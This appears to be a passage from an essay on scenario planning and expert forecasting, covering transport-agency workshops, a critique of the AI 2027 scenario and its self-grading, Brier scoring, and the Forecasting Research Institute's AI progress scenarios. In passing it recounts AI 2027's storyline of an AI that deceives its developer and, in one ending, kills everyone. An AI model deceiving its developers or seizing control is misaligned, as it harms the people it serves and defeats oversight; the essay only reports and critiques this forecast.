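Some supporters of scenario planning might reject the test altogether. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue that probabilities are legitimate only in closed systems, where people can list every possibility, and not in the open world that scenario planning is for. This is a reason not to demand a probability for Dilys's Swansea, but it doesn't protect her readers, who will probably form some impression of how likely her world is even if nobody asks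 for a number. Derbyshire and colleagues also want more experiments, and note that researchers have tested few of the 23 or so approaches to creating scenarios.

Scenarios can reduce overconfidence and distort judgement in the same way, by making a future that an expert had ignored seem believable. If a researcher asks her for a range, she widens it, which looks like less overconfidence. If the researcher asks for the probability of each future, she raises the probability of this one without lowering the others enough, which looks like distortion. The scenario probably helps her if she had only one future in mind beforehand, but may leave her worse off if she had already considered many.

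### Highways, ports and poker chips

Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like the experts at a foresight exercise. They ran workshops at three American transport agencies, which planned to use the workshops' advice. Executives, planners and other specialists judged investments for the next thirty years, such as highways, rail lines and ports.

Before the workshop, participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each participant at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of organisation. Participants read a detailed account of their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed what it implied. They divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that future, vetoed up to three as wasteful, and showed their choices with poker chips. They then answered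 the original questions again. After lunch they saw all the scenarios, compared the results and answered a third time.

At the ocean port, where experts assessed 15 investments, average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% at the end. The average barely moved because some experts became more confident and others less. The experts had not ignored the scenarios, since they changed 198 of their 285 judgements.

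Judgements also moved towards the scenario people had worked on. Among the judgements that changed after the morning session, 39 of the 62 about investments that suited the scenario became more favourable, and 48 of the 70 about investments that didn't suit it became less favourable. Experts who had been certain at the start changed 19 of 52 judgements (37%), compared with 71% of judgements overall.

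The follow-up questions asked what the agency should do, without assuming the scenario would come true. The experts were assigned to scenarios at random, which gave them no evidence about which future was coming, so ideally the assignment alone wouldn't have changed their advice. Some may have had a good reason to change it that applied in other futures too, such as a previously overlooked weakness in a rail line. But others probably gave too much weight to the scenario they had spent the morning on.

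The size of the shift is uncertain because Phadnis and colleagues used each group's own votes to decide which investments suited its scenario. An expert who had come to like a port for any reason would tend to give it points and then recommend it. Each expert also made many judgements, and treating these as separate observations makes the results look more certain than they are.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways to invest, from funding specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw several scenarios. Choosing more flexible options is a sensible response to an uncertain future, and it didn't require anyone to decide which scenario was most likely. But none of the workshops had a control group, and a day of discussing thirty-year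 investments might make people more cautious even without scenarios.

### One path to 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, depends much more on a single story. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research and builds systems far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races against China and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

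Unlike the vision of Dilys, *AI 2027* is partly a forecast. It gives two main reasons for writing out a single path. Working through a complete story made its authors notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. Concrete predictions would also let people check later who had been right, so *AI 2027* invites critics to publish scenarios of their own.

AI 2027 gives 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to reach this level, though its median estimates are later. It doesn't claim that everything in the scenario will probably happen. If 2027 had a 20% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the best single guess and still have an 80% chance of being wrong. Someone who remembers only the title would not know how uncertain the date is.

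Critics raised several objections:

- The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the story needs many uncertain things to happen together. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post about the Istanbul experiment, takes a similar line on futurists in general and suggests counting the details they add to their predictions.
- Ali Farhadi, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to have a basis in scientific evidence.
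- A blogger called titotal examined the model behind the dates and argued that its assumptions about accelerating progress did most of the work, so that the data hardly mattered.
- Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that the AI in the story gains extraordinary means of attack while people's defences barely improve.

Marcus is right about the story, but his objection applies less to its outcome. OpenBrain, its spies and its committee will almost certainly not appear as written, but AI could still surpass people by some other route, just as Swansea could live on income from AI without the water board. Titotal's criticism is more serious for the date, because a mistake in the model affects every version of the story that relies on that model. Buterin's objection is the most useful for discussion, because he identifies a step that others can rewrite to change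 the ending.

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that AI was progressing at very roughly 65% of the story's pace on the quantities they could measure, and judged most of their other predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, a year of progress in the story takes about 18 months. For example, they had predicted that coding agents would score 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best published scores that summer were around 75%.

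The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a grade that showed they had predicted faster progress than occurred. But they graded their own work, and the single figure depends on which predictions they included and how they combined them. The 2025 chapters also contain few of the claims that critics dispute most. A correct prediction about coding agents is little evidence that an AI would deceive the company that built it. Checking the later chapters takes more than one round of grading, and the forecasters updated their grading in July 2026.

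Scoring would also be more informative if each prediction had a probability. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. In a story, the event happens but has no stated probability, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether the writer was almost certain of it or just needed an event at that point in the plot.

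A vision meant only to provoke thought needs a different test. The Swansea vision succeeds if it leads experts to ask who could bargain with data-centre companies, rather than just enjoy the story, even if the water board never gets its shares. A writer shouldn't switch between the two standards, claiming foresight for the details that come true and calling the rest illustration. To prevent this, the writer can mark in advance which details are predictions and give each a date and a probability.

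### Asking for numbers without trusting the story

The evidence is mixed for the most obvious safeguard, which is to use several contrasting visions. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, conflicting scenarios didn't lower participants' confidence. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that when people made forecasts based on one scenario, those who had also seen an opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts in the direction of that first scenario and were more confident in them. Apparently an optimistic scenario seems more optimistic next to a pessimistic one. It may be better to have people write down what follows from the first vision before they see the second.

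Contrasting visions can still show experts that the same question has several possible answers, and the transport planners did move towards more flexible investments. But an organiser shouldn't assume that a hopeful story and a frightening one will balance out to an accurate forecast.

Asking for probabilities before and after the exercise shows whether the story changed people's estimates. This works better if the organiser also assigns different visions to different groups at random. Suppose every group starts with an average of 20% for the claim that most adults in Wales will live without wages by 2045. After the exercise, the groups that read about Dilys say 35%, while those that read about a Swansea full of new jobs say 12%. The 23-point difference comes from which vision people happened to receive. The organiser can show everyone these figures and ask what they learned that would justify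 the change. However, giving a first estimate may make people reluctant to revise it, since few experts like to seem easily swayed.

The wording of the question can help too. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Originally, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when they answered in numbers of men out of 100, and to 11% when they did both. An organiser could ask, "Of 100 possible futures, in how many does the water board get shares?" and "In how many of those does it pay the income to households?" Futures are harder to count than men in a survey, and this wording hasn't worked on every problem of this kind. But it makes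 the futures that a scenario leaves out easier to notice.

The last safeguard is to ask experts what would follow if a scenario came true, and separately how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, does this with short descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms human software engineers and compresses years of research into weeks. These descriptions have no characters and hardly any plot, so they give readers less to picture than *AI 2027* does.

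The institute asks its expert panel to predict what share of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that each of the three descriptions fits best. The shares must add up to 100%. In results published in November 2025, the average expert gave 28% to slow progress, 23% to rapid progress and about half to moderate progress. The institute can score these predictions against the panel's later vote. If the outcome is mixed, such as brilliant software but clumsy robots, panel members can still vote for the description that fits best, though two experts could look at the same 2030 and choose different ones.

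Separating the two questions shows disagreements that a single forecast would hide. The following invented economists both expect average growth of 3.7% a year:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First economist: chance of each scenario** | 30% | 50% | 20% | |
| **First economist: growth in that scenario** | 2% | 3% | 8% | 3.7% |
| **Second economist: chance of each scenario** | 10% | 40% | 50% | |
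| **Second economist: growth in that scenario** | 2% | 3% | 4.6% | 3.7% |

The overall figure is the sum of each growth rate multiplied by the chance of its scenario. For the first economist, this is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.7. She thinks rapid progress is unlikely but would transform the economy, while her colleague thinks it is as likely as not and would have a much smaller effect. If they compared only their overall figures, they could believe that they agreed.

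In 2026 the institute used the three descriptions to ask economists and other groups about the American economy. Economists expected that, if progress is rapid, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% to about 55% by 2050. The institute found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. A group that disagrees in this way could learn more by assuming rapid progress and asking why one economist expects growth of 8% and another 4.6% than by arguing again about dates.

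As with the predictions at Threshold 2030, though, nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the scenarios that don't come about.
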